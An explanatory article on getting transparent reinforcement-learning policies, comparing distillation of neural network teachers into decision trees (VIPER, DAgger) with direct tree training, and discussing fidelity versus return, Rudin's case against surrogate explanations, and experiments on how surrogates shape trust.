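# Distilling a Black-Box Policy into a Transparent Model or Training a Transparent Model from the Start

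## The two routes to a transparent policy

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts it so that later actions bring more reward. The controller is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with thousands of adjustable numbers or far more. It may perform very well, but a person who inspects it sees only those numbers. Engineers who have to inspect, repair or certify a controller therefore look for a transparent model, one whose whole decision process a person can read and follow. They usually choose a small decision tree.

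There are two ways to get a transparent policy. Distillation starts from a trained policy, the teacher, and fits a transparent model, the student, to the teacher's behaviour. Direct training has no teacher and optimises the transparent model on the reward. Both put a readable model in control, but they can lose performance at different points.

### A pole on a cart

The standard small example is cart-pole, described in full on Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page, which documents a common software version. A pole stands on a cart, attached by a free hinge, and the cart runs along a frictionless track. At every step the controller receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Each episode starts with the pole close to upright and all four values drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends when the pole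 tips past 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. An older version stops at 200 steps, so a perfect score is 200 in some papers and 500 in others.

The four measurements at one moment make up the state, and each push is an action. The reward is a number that follows each action, and in cart-pole it is 1 for every step. A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. The whole task is formally a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the reward for each action in each state, the probability of each next state, and the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The measurements therefore include the two velocities, because position and angle alone would not show whether the pole was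 falling or recovering.

The return is the total reward that a policy collects over an episode. Averaged over many episodes, it is the quantity that training tries to maximise:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. E is the average over starting states and chance events. The discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1, the return in cart-pole is the number of steps before the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Researchers often train with a discount but report the undiscounted total.

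The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. The Q-value is the same thing for a state and an action together. It is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The difference between the Q-values of the available actions shows how much a decision matters. When the pole is upright and still, pushing left and pushing right have almost the same Q-value, because the next push can undo a mistake. But if the pole has almost tipped too far to recover, the wrong push loses all later rewards, and the two Q-values can differ by hundreds of steps' worth of reward.

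### How a neural network learns a policy

A neural network for cart-pole passes the four measurements through layers of weighted sums and curved functions. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) used two layers of 64 neurons, or roughly 4,600 weights for this task. Such networks are trained by gradient descent, which uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce some measure of error, moves all the weights slightly that way, and repeats. In Q-learning, the network outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the reward received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. The finished policy takes the action with the highest estimate. This kind of network is called a deep Q-network, or DQN. In policy-gradient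 methods, the network outputs a probability for each action. The algorithm runs the policy, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than the policy's average from that state (the advantage, Q minus V), and makes the better actions more likely. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a popular policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can shift the probabilities.

### Decision trees and why gradients fail on them

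A decision tree policy chooses an action through a branching series of tests. Each internal node compares one measurement with a fixed threshold, and the result decides which branch to follow. Each path ends at a leaf, which holds an action. The depth of the tree is the largest number of tests on any path from the top node, or root, to a leaf, so a tree of depth 2 has at most three tests and four leaves.

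Here is a two-level tree for the cart. Negative numbers mean left, and angles are in radians:

```
Is the pole's angular velocity ≤ 0?
├─ yes: Is the pole's angle ≤ 0.04?
│       ├─ yes: push left
│       └─ no:  push right
└─ no:  Is the pole's angle ≤ −0.04?
        ├─ yes: push left
        └─ no:  push right
```

The layout follows Vos and Verwer's description of a four-leaf tree they trained, with round numbers as thresholds for illustration. If the pole leans 0.02 to the right and is turning left, the angular velocity is below zero and the angle is below 0.04, so the action is to push the cart left. This swings the pole back towards the right, which slows its leftward turn.

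Because the two angle thresholds differ, the controller slows the pole's swing. When the pole is near upright, the controller pushes the cart towards the side the pole is turning to, before the pole overshoots. If both thresholds were zero, the root test would have no effect, and the cart would always be pushed towards the side the pole leaned to. A reader can also see that no test uses the cart's position, so nothing in the tree directly keeps the cart away from the end of the track. This matters little over 500 steps, since Vos and Verwer got near-optimal returns on cart-pole with four leaves (taking the best of six runs). Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, needed only one test and two leaves for a variant in which the cart also has to travel to the right.

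Ordinary gradient descent cannot train such a tree, even though it looks far simpler than a network with 4,600 weights. Gradient descent needs a small change in a parameter to produce a small change in the output. If the threshold moves from 0.04 to 0.041, the action stays the same for almost every state, so the gradient is zero. For the few states in between, the action flips from right to left, and the gradient does not exist. In both cases, there is no gradient to indicate which way to move the threshold. The choice of measurement has no gradient either, because there is no halfway point between testing the angle and testing the velocity. The nodes also depend on one another. A change to a split near the top can send states down entirely different paths, as Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) note in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*.

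Supervised learning, where every training example comes with its correct answer, can avoid this problem without using a gradient. An algorithm such as CART (classification and regression trees) tries the available measurements and thresholds, keeps the split that best separates the answers, and repeats the search within each resulting group. But a reinforcement learner isn't given correct answers. The reward measures how long the pole stayed up, not which push was right in which state. Distillation gets the correct answers from a teacher, while direct training has to work without them.

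Trees are not the only transparent form:

- A linear rule compares weighted sums of the measurements, and *EVOTER*, a rule-learning system from *EVOTER* (2022), produced one for cart-pole that sets 0.11 times the cart's velocity against 0.87 times the pole's angle, a slanted boundary that a four-level tree could only approximate in steps.
- An additive model gives each measurement its own curve and adds up the results, so that a person can study one curve at a time.
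- A short program can mix arithmetic with conditions, as in the cart-pole controller that *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) prints, where a weighted sum sets the push and an override takes over at large tilts.
- A formula computes the action from a single algebraic expression, and the search in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) found cart-pole formulas with a complexity score of 13 that came close to a neural network scoring 2,471.

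### What "readable" means

Papers in this field use the word "interpretable" rather loosely. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that the word covers several properties and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should specify which one they mean. Two of his distinctions matter most for a finished controller.

A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once. Lipton's working test is whether someone with the input and the parameters could step through every calculation by hand in reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The cart tree above is both simulatable and decomposable. Lipton also names algorithmic transparency, which is about whether anyone can say in advance that the training procedure will converge, and to what.

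A tree of a thousand nodes is still decomposable, since every node is a plain comparison such as "angle ≤ 0.04". Whether it is simulatable depends on what the term requires. The tree has about 500 leaves and, if well balanced, is nine tests deep, so a person can work out any one action with nine comparisons. But nobody can hold 500 separate rules in mind and say how the policy behaves overall, so the tree is not simulatable in the stricter sense, which requires grasping the entire model at once. Lipton noticed this gap between the size of a tree and the length of a path through it, and suggested that simulatability might divide into two kinds accordingly.

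A questionnaire in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) tests two abilities using a decision tree for cart-pole. In one item, respondents work out which action the tree takes for a given pole velocity, pole angle and cart position. In another, they judge whether the tree treats left and right symmetrically, as the physics of the problem does. The length of one path limits the difficulty of the first task, while the second gets harder with every node in the tree.

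Bastani and colleagues extracted trees of this size, one with 769 nodes for the Atari game Pong and one with 9,757 for a simulated running robot. They wanted trees that a computer could verify, and such trees need not be small. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, accept that such policies are transparent but consider them to have too many rules to be interpretable. There is no agreed cut-off. Vos and Verwer stop at 16 leaves in their main comparison, while the trees of Marton and colleagues average about 50 nodes. Lipton believes that no class of model is inherently readable, and that a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

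Even a small model may not be decomposable, because decomposability requires inputs that mean something to a person. A three-node tree is not decomposable if its tests compare single pixels or some engineered combination of a dozen sensors.

Lipton wrote mainly about supervised learning, and his definitions do not cover the difficulty that each of a controller's actions changes the next state. Someone who can work out every push by hand still cannot tell from the tree alone whether the pole will stay up for 500 steps, because that also depends on the physics of the cart.

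### The steps, and where each route can lose return

Both routes begin with someone choosing a class of transparent model and a limit on its size. This choice may lower the best achievable return. The restriction shortfall is the difference in return between the best policy of any kind and the best one the class can express. It is usually unknown, but for small tasks with known probabilities, Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, could search for the provably best tree of a given size. Trees with seven tests came close to the unrestricted optimum in 8 of their 13 tasks. The search shortfall is the difference in return between the best policy in the class and the one the algorithm produces. For any finished tree, the two shortfalls add up to the difference in return between it and the best possible policy.

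Distillation, in outline, goes like this:

1. Train a teacher, usually a neural network, on the reward.
2. Run a policy in the task and record the states it visits, with the teacher's action in each.
3. Fit the student to those records by supervised learning.
4. Let the student act, add the teacher's actions for the states it reaches, and fit again.
5. Keep the student with the highest return.

VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, is the best-known example of distilling a policy into a transparent model. Return can be lost at three stages. The teacher may be poorly trained, in which case a student that copies it faithfully is also a poor policy. The records used to train the student may omit states that it will meet once it is in control, which is why they are collected in repeated rounds. Finally, the student may be too small to reproduce what the teacher does. Fidelity measures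 how often the student chooses the action the teacher would choose. Conversion loss is the drop in return between the trained policy and the transparent model made from it. For the running robot, the network scored 4,189 and the tree 4,014, a conversion loss of about 4 percent. The loss can also be negative, as Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues report for small trees that outscored their teachers on simple control tasks.

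The fitting step can cause a subtler loss because it rewards agreement with the teacher rather than return. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) shows this on a grid of four cells. A tree with one test can represent a perfect policy, which goes right from the left-hand cells and down from the right-hand ones. In the goal cell every action earns the same, so a perfect teacher may go left there. That teacher uses three actions, but a one-test tree has only two leaves, and the student may use one of them to copy the teacher's choice in the goal cell, which has no effect on return. When the teacher chose at random among equally good actions, VIPER found the perfect tree almost every time.

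Direct training replaces the teacher with a loop:

1. Start from a simple tree, for instance a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
2. Run the tree in the task and record states, actions and rewards.
3. Change the tests and leaves so that actions with better results become more likely.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the return stops improving.
5. Turn any remaining probabilities into fixed actions and keep the best tree.

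SYMPOL, from Marton and colleagues, and DTPO, from Vos and Verwer (2024), both work roughly along these lines. There is no teacher whose errors could be passed on to the tree, and the return guides every change. But the tests and leaves are hard to improve without a usable gradient, so training can easily settle on a mediocre tree, which is a case of search shortfall. Some methods grow the tree one split at a time and can never revise a bad early split. Others train a "soft" tree, in which a state goes partly down both branches so that gradients exist, and harden it into a normal tree afterwards. The hardened tree is a different policy from the one optimised, so a method without a teacher can still suffer a conversion loss. Fixing each leaf's action after training can also cause a small conversion loss, because a leaf that pushed right 55 percent of the time during training will now push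 right every time.

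## Deciding whether the transparent model will act or explain

An engineer who has distilled a network into a small tree can either replace the network with the tree as the controller, or leave the network in control and use the tree as a surrogate, a transparent model that describes what the network does. This choice arises only with distillation, since direct training leaves no network to describe. The engineer should make it before fitting the tree, because it determines what to measure. A tree used as the controller needs a high return more than it needs fidelity, which is how closely it copies the network, while a surrogate needs high fidelity and its own return hardly matters.

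### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

The distinction is older than deep reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, researchers extracted if-then rules from small neural networks that classified data. They commonly judged the rules on four criteria: fidelity to the network, accuracy on the real task, consistency between training runs, and comprehensibility. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. When the network misclassifies an example, the rules must either repeat the mistake, which lowers their accuracy, or correct it, which lowers their fidelity. An algorithm that Zhou had published with two colleagues could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or the reverse, depending on its settings, and neither result was clearly better by the four criteria. Many researchers had also found that extracted rules classified new examples better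 than the network did. Raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would have lowered their accuracy to the network's level.

Zhou's solution was to choose between fidelity and accuracy according to what the rules are for. Someone who wants an accurate, readable classifier is extracting rules *using* a neural network and should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand a trained network is extracting rules *for* it and should ignore accuracy. In the second case, rules that outperform the network are a bad sign, because they no longer show how it works.

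Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, carried the dilemma over to agents, where it gets worse. A controller has no list of correct actions, so return has to stand in for accuracy. Very different policies can earn the same return, which means that matching the teacher's return does not show that the student behaves like the teacher. There is also more than one kind of fidelity, since someone has to choose the states in which to compare the two policies:

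- **States the teacher visits.** This is the natural choice for a surrogate, because these are the states in which the network will really act.
- **States the student visits when it is in control.** These drift away from the teacher's states, since one different action leads to a different next state and the differences build up. Researchers call this drift covariate shift.
- **States someone picks because they matter**, such as the moments before a crash.

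A student can score well on one of these and badly on another, and none of them measures return. In Bewley's earlier work on simulated driving, the largest trees matched the original policies on more than 99.9% of unseen test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) reports a similar mismatch on Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, a simple regression model chose the network's action 82.9% of the time and still played badly. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with its teacher only 54.7% of the time and scored slightly higher. The Road Runner tree is therefore a successful controller, but it is wrong almost half the time as an explanation of the network.

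Comparing actions on recorded states can also miss problems that appear only when the model controls the system. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a pole-balancing network that could apply any amount of force, and a tree distilled from it that could apply only fixed levels. On the same recorded states, the tree's output looked like a stepped version of the network's. When the tree controlled the system, it switched rapidly between pushing left and right, where the network had pushed smoothly. Return may not reveal this either, because a reward for keeping the pole up does not penalise rough pushing. Someone who plans to install the tree on a real machine should therefore check how the machine moves as well as the tree's return.

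Bewley, like Zhou, sees no coherent middle ground between replacing a black box and interpreting it, and criticises several papers for blurring the two, including the VIPER paper by Bastani and colleagues. Bewley reads that paper's proofs about the tree as claims about the network, and doubts them because VIPER fits the tree to states that the network itself may not visit. This would be a serious fault if anyone ran the network relying on those proofs, but if the tree is the controller, its user needs proofs about the tree.

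### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument against surrogates comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wrote about predictions in courts and hospitals, not about controllers. By an "explanation" she means a surrogate, a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. Her argument has four main premises, and not all of them hold when the student replaces the network.

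**A surrogate that computed exactly what a black box computes would make the black box unnecessary.** A surrogate that someone keeps alongside a black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. Exact copies do exist for some models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns an ensemble of many trees into the smallest single tree with the same output for every input. The tree can then replace the ensemble, as Rudin would expect. But she also infers that the original must have been interpretable all along, which doesn't follow, because even the smallest exact copy may be too big to read. If the surrogate will act, the fact that it could replace the black box is a reason to use it rather than an objection to it, and it needs to be good at the task but not exact.

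**An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases.** Rudin concludes that people cannot trust such an explanation, and so cannot trust the black box either. How much the errors matter depends on where they occur. A cart-pole surrogate that errs only when the pole is upright does little harm, but one that errs when the pole is about to fall misses the decisions an inspector most needs to see. Those decisions are rare enough that both surrogates can have the same 90% fidelity. Once the student tree is in control, disagreeing with the teacher no longer makes it a wrong explanation, because the tree completely describes its own decisions. Disagreement then matters only if it lowers return.

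**A surrogate can match the outputs while using different features.** Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores in which race had a significant weight, even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and COMPAS seems to follow a curve in age that a linear model cannot reproduce. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) reports that once analysts subtract this curve, they find no evidence for ProPublica's claim using machine learning methods. The formula is secret, so COMPAS may still use race, but the surrogate could not show that it does.

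*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves with a small example that this can happen even at perfect fidelity. Take two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in the data. The black box outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the surrogate outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0. The two models agree on all the data but use different features. The example also shows a gap in Rudin's first premise. Perfect fidelity on the data does not make the original unnecessary, because the models can disagree on new inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ.

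Such correlations are common in controllers. A push to the right speeds the cart up to the right and swings the pole to the left, so the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity tend to change together. A surrogate might test the cart's velocity where the network relies on the pole's angular velocity, and the two would still agree in normal operation. If someone then knocked the pole, only the angular velocity would change at first, and the surrogate could predict the wrong push. A tree that controls the cart itself shows which features determine the push. It can still use the cart's velocity as a stand-in and push the wrong way after a knock, but a reader can see the test that caused the error.

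**Two models are harder to debug than one.** When the surrogate describes a strange action, the fault may lie in the network or in the surrogate. If engineers deploy the distilled tree in place of the network, they can test and repair the tree without examining the network, but they may still need to find out whether a fault came from the network or from the fitting. The premise therefore still applies in part to a deployed tree. It does not apply to direct training, which involves only one model.

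Rudin suggests calling surrogates summaries of predictions rather than explanations. That seems right for a tree used alongside a network, and the new name would discourage readers from treating the tree's tests as the reasons for the network's outputs.

### Agreement over a whole episode

Rudin's tenth refers to separate cases, one defendant after another. A controller makes hundreds of linked decisions, and an inspector may want to know whether the surrogate describes a whole episode correctly. Suppose its fidelity is 99% and disagreements are independent from one step to the next. The probability of a 200-step cart-pole episode without any disagreement is then

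0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The average episode would contain two disagreements. For a 90% chance of 200 steps without one, fidelity would have to be about 99.95%.

Independence is unrealistic, though. Successive states are usually close together, so disagreements between the two policies will often come in runs. If every run lasted ten steps and runs started at random, 99% fidelity would mean one run every five episodes on average, and about 82% of episodes would have none. Such a surrogate would describe most episodes perfectly, but the few it described badly might well be the unusual ones that prompted the inspection.

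While the network chooses the actions, the student's disagreements don't affect the next state. Once the student chooses them, covariate shift sets in, the 99% figure no longer applies, and more disagreements may follow. But a different push isn't necessarily a worse one, and the pole can recover from many mistakes. The 13% is therefore not an estimate of how often a deployed student succeeds. To find that out, we have to run the student and add up the rewards.

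### Surrogates built to explain agents

Some researchers build surrogates that they never intend to put in control. TripleTree (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) needs only a recording of states, actions and rewards, not access to the network. It chooses splits that separate different actions, high from low future reward, and states moving in different directions, and the user sets the weight of each criterion. Every leaf then holds a predicted action, an estimated value, the average change in the state, and the probabilities of moving to other leaves. A person can use these to trace likely paths through the task or ask what would have changed an action. For a simulated car on a straight road, one answer was that the car would have accelerated in the opposite direction if its speed had been 0.045 or more.

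Bewley and Lawry applied TripleTree to a network that lands a simulated spacecraft, the highest-scoring one in a public collection. They grew a tree from 100,000 observations and chose a version with 450 leaves. The task is symmetric, but the tree revealed asymmetries in the network's behavior that its high return had hidden. The network got a higher return when landing from the left. From the right, it took a wider route and sometimes missed the landing zone, then shuffled along the ground into position. It also recovered smoothly from a tilt to one side but overshot when correcting a tilt to the other.

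This is a good reply to Rudin, since an imperfect surrogate can still find real faults. Rudin and Carlson concede this for images, where an explanation sometimes shows that a network relied on the wrong part of the picture. An engineer can check a suspected fault on the network itself, for instance by starting the lander from mirrored positions. If the surrogate was wrong, she loses only a little time. But surrogates are much less useful for ruling faults out, because one that shows no fault gives her nothing to check, and the network may still fail in the states where the two disagree.

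Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, used a surrogate's rules to improve the original network. The rules divide the states into regions with slanted boundaries, and each region has a linear formula for the action. They measured fidelity and return separately on nine control tasks, aiming for a surrogate whose return was close to the network's rather than as high as possible. That is a sensible target for a surrogate, although equal returns would not prove that the two behave the same way.

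A tree can also be the basis for an explanation in words. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distil the agent into a decision tree, then prompt a large language model to write an explanation from the tests on the path from root to leaf for the state in question. They tried this on a simulated rescue mission in which one agent clears rubble and another treats victims. In some states, an agent that preferred exploring would have made the same move as one that preferred rescuing. When the agent was an explorer, explanations based on the path identified its strategy in 90% of these ambiguous cases. Without the path, the language model defaulted to a preference for rescuing and never identified the strategy correctly, even when it had examples of the agent's behaviour.

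Zhang and colleagues also ran a study in which 29 people predicted the agent's next move more accurately with these explanations than with none, or with the bare path written out as text. But the participants could not reliably spot false statements in the explanations, and some even liked explanations that they knew did not fit the agent's strategy. Copying the agent into a tree can introduce errors, and so can turning the path into prose. The agents in the main tests followed hand-written rules so that the researchers would know the agents' true aims. A trained network would probably be harder to copy.

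Zhang and colleagues accept that such an explanation is not guaranteed to match how the agent actually decides. They argue that it only needs to be faithful enough to be useful, like people's rough ideas of how a pet thinks. This is reasonable for someone who works next to a robot and wants to guess its next move, but much less so for someone who has to approve the robot, because approval depends on rare cases that a roughly right explanation can leave out.

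### Misleading surrogates and trust

An engineer can compare a surrogate with the network, but judges, regulators and operators may see only the surrogate. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how this affects trust, using bail decisions as an example. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a risk model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates. Because the model was a readable set of rules, they could show some students the model itself and others one of three surrogates. Each of the 41 students in this stage saw one version and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

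| What the students saw | Race and gender appear | Jail terms and missed court dates appear | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Trust depended on which features appeared in the explanations, even though fidelity was almost the same throughout and the researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The groups had only about ten people each, but a difference between 9% and 88% is hard to attribute to chance. Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students question the model interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to prove that interactive questioning works, though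 it makes sense that a user who can choose the question is harder to mislead.

Researchers designed these surrogates to mislead, but *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) showed that accurate information can have a similar effect. The model in the study predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. All 83 participants saw candidates' profiles and the model's predictions, and some also saw accuracy figures, charts and similar past candidates. These details were correct but useless for judging the model. For example, its accuracy of 93.7% was lower than the 94.8% from predicting that every candidate would pass. Participants who saw all the details followed the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% for the others, and reported more trust than those who saw the least. No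 group was shown the model's one-line rule, and no participant worked it out.

An explanation's omissions seem to matter as much as its contents. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment on answers from language models, defining false trust as the share of answers people judged correct that were wrong. False trust was very high when explanations were generated afterwards to support an answer, and lowest when they gave both the merits and the demerits of the answer. The equivalent for a surrogate would be to show where it disagrees with the network, and Bewley likewise recommends making its uncertainties explicit.

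None of these three experiments involved a controller, so the size of the effect may differ for controllers. But the bail experiment shows why the transparent model should be installed. Everyone who reads an installed model sees the actual rules, as some of the students did.

### When a network is hard to replace

Rudin argues that black boxes, usually defended for their performance, often have no significant advantage over simpler models when the data are structured and the features are naturally meaningful. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. In her main example, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predict re-arrest in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms came within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset.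 Being able to read the results helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. For raw pixels or sensor recordings, or where algorithms differ greatly in performance, Rudin and Carlson suggest considering a neural network.

Cart-pole is well within Rudin's scope. Its four measurements each have a physical meaning, and a tree with four leaves can balance the pole. Atari games played from the screen are outside that scope. Qian and Zhao used a neural network to compress the images into 16 numbers before fitting their trees. One tree first splits on whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, and Qian and Zhao admit that these features have no clear meaning. The tree replaces only the last step of the network, so the image processing is as opaque as before. Rudin argues that designers can build some interpretability into vision models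 too, but the example she and Carlson give is a neural network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples, which is far from a model that someone can read from top to bottom.

Rudin's evidence is also limited because it comes from prediction tasks with known right answers. In control, errors carry over into later states, and the search shortfall may be large. She accepts that interpretable models can take much more computation and expert effort to build. Her examples make it reasonable to expect a good transparent controller when the inputs are few and meaningful, but only measured returns can show whether one exists for a particular task.

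Where no transparent controller is workable, a surrogate may be the best option. But inputs that make a transparent controller unworkable usually do the same to a transparent surrogate. TripleTree assumes that every feature has a plain meaning, and Zhang and colleagues' trees cannot work from images. One workaround is to fit the surrogate to the positions and speeds of objects while the network continues to use pixels, but the surrogate then uses different features from the network by design, and Rudin's COMPAS objection applies in full. The case for a surrogate is stronger when the inputs are readable and something else prevents replacement, such as a supplier who keeps the controller secret or a small tree whose reward is far too low.

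Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. For a controller, that would mean also training a transparent policy and publishing its return next to the network's.

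## Distilling a neural network policy into a decision tree

Once the neural network has labeled a set of states with actions, fitting a decision tree to them with CART is routine. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing which states to label and how much weight to give each one.

### Preparing the teacher and the student

Distillation starts with training the teacher network and testing it over many episodes, because the student tree learns everything from it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled ten trained networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, the tree averaged 233 points and its teacher only 149. They suspect that the teacher was overfitted. It was a poor teacher whatever the cause, since *DiPRL* (2026), which proposes a way to train program-like policies, reports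 283 on the same task for a network trained with the same algorithm, PPO. A tree scoring 233 would be 50 points worse than that network.

A student also cannot be expected to gain a property its teacher lacks. Bastani and colleagues had a cart-pole network that kept the pole from falling but did not bring it to rest. When they wanted a tree that would bring the pole to rest, they instead distilled a classical controller that plans with a model of the physics.

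Next, the engineer chooses the tree's inputs, which can differ from the network's. For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used a network that takes the screen image as input and a tree that takes numbers describing the motion of the ball and paddle. Both inputs describe the same moment, so the network's action for the image can serve as the label for the numbers. Someone has to write the program that extracts those numbers, and any errors it makes carry over to the tree.

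The engineer also sets a size limit, because CART will otherwise keep splitting to reproduce finer details of the teacher's behaviour. Ringer and Tokic's cart-pole tree grew far larger than the task needs, but their tree for MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, stopped at 340 leaves even when they allowed 2,048.

The simplest form of distillation collects records from the teacher once and fits a tree that matches as many of them as possible. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) does this for a team of communicating agents, using 100,000 records of 50 measurements each from 1,000 episodes. The trees have about 1,800 tests per agent at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20.

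### Why copying the teacher's own trajectories can fail

Researchers call this simple form behaviour cloning. Its weakness is covariate shift, because the records contain only states that the teacher reaches. A good cart-pole teacher keeps the pole nearly upright, so the records contain few examples of a pole leaning badly. If the student tips the pole further than in any recorded state, the tree still produces an action, because every state leads to some leaf. But that leaf was fitted only to states where the pole leaned less, so another mistake is more likely.

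Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Suppose an episode has T steps, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits. Then

J(student) ≥ J(teacher) − T²ε

At each of the T steps, the student has a chance of roughly ε of making its first mistake. After that mistake, it can lose the reward for every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected loss is therefore at most on the order of T²ε.

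For cart-pole with 200 steps and 99% agreement, the possible loss is 400 steps, which is more than the whole episode, so the bound guarantees nothing. Raising agreement to 99.9% reduces the possible loss to 40 steps. In some tasks the loss does grow with the square of the episode length T, but in many the loss is smaller. Ringer and Tokic's cart-pole tree, fitted to teacher-generated actions, averaged 488 out of 500.

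Ross and colleagues demonstrated the failure in two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear controller learned from shrunken screen images to copy how a person steered around a track floating in space. Recording more laps did not reduce its falls, because most laps were very similar and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The student often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed stuck, because the teacher's records had no example of that position.

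### How DAgger collects the missing states

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed. It works as follows:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a first student.
2. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each of these states with the action the teacher would take there.
4. Add the new records to all the earlier ones and fit a new student to the whole collection.
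5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the student that performs best in validation.

In step 3, the student's action determines what happens next, and the teacher's action is used only as a label. An episode in which the kart drifts towards the edge therefore yields a series of examples of how to steer back. After 15 rounds with one lap of data each, the kart no longer fell off the track. A student trained to play Mario learned to get unstuck.

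The first students can be so bad that they fill the collection with useless states, so DAgger lets the teacher take some of the actions in the early rounds. In the Mario experiment, halving the teacher's share each round gave an average distance of 3,030 per stage, slightly more than the 2,980 when the student acted alone from the second round. But Ross and colleagues found that letting the student act alone from the second round often works best.

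DAgger suits neural network teachers well because a network can label thousands of states almost instantly, while a person would tire of the task. DAgger also needs an environment where a bad student can act without doing damage, usually a simulator, and this requirement is harder to meet.

The repair also improves the bound. Let ε now be the share of disagreements in the states that the student visits. Let u be the most return that a single wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. Then

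J(student) ≥ J(teacher) − uTε

To see why, suppose the student controls the first few steps of an episode and the teacher controls the rest. Giving the student one more step changes nothing if both choose the same action at that step, and lowers the expected return by at most u if they don't. Over T steps, the total reduction is at most uTε.

If a wrong push in cart-pole never loses more than five steps, 99% agreement over 200 steps limits the total loss to 10 steps. But if one wrong push can drop the pole at the start of an episode, u is close to 200 and the limit is about 400 steps, the same as for behaviour cloning. DAgger's guarantee is therefore much better than behaviour cloning's only where the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes.

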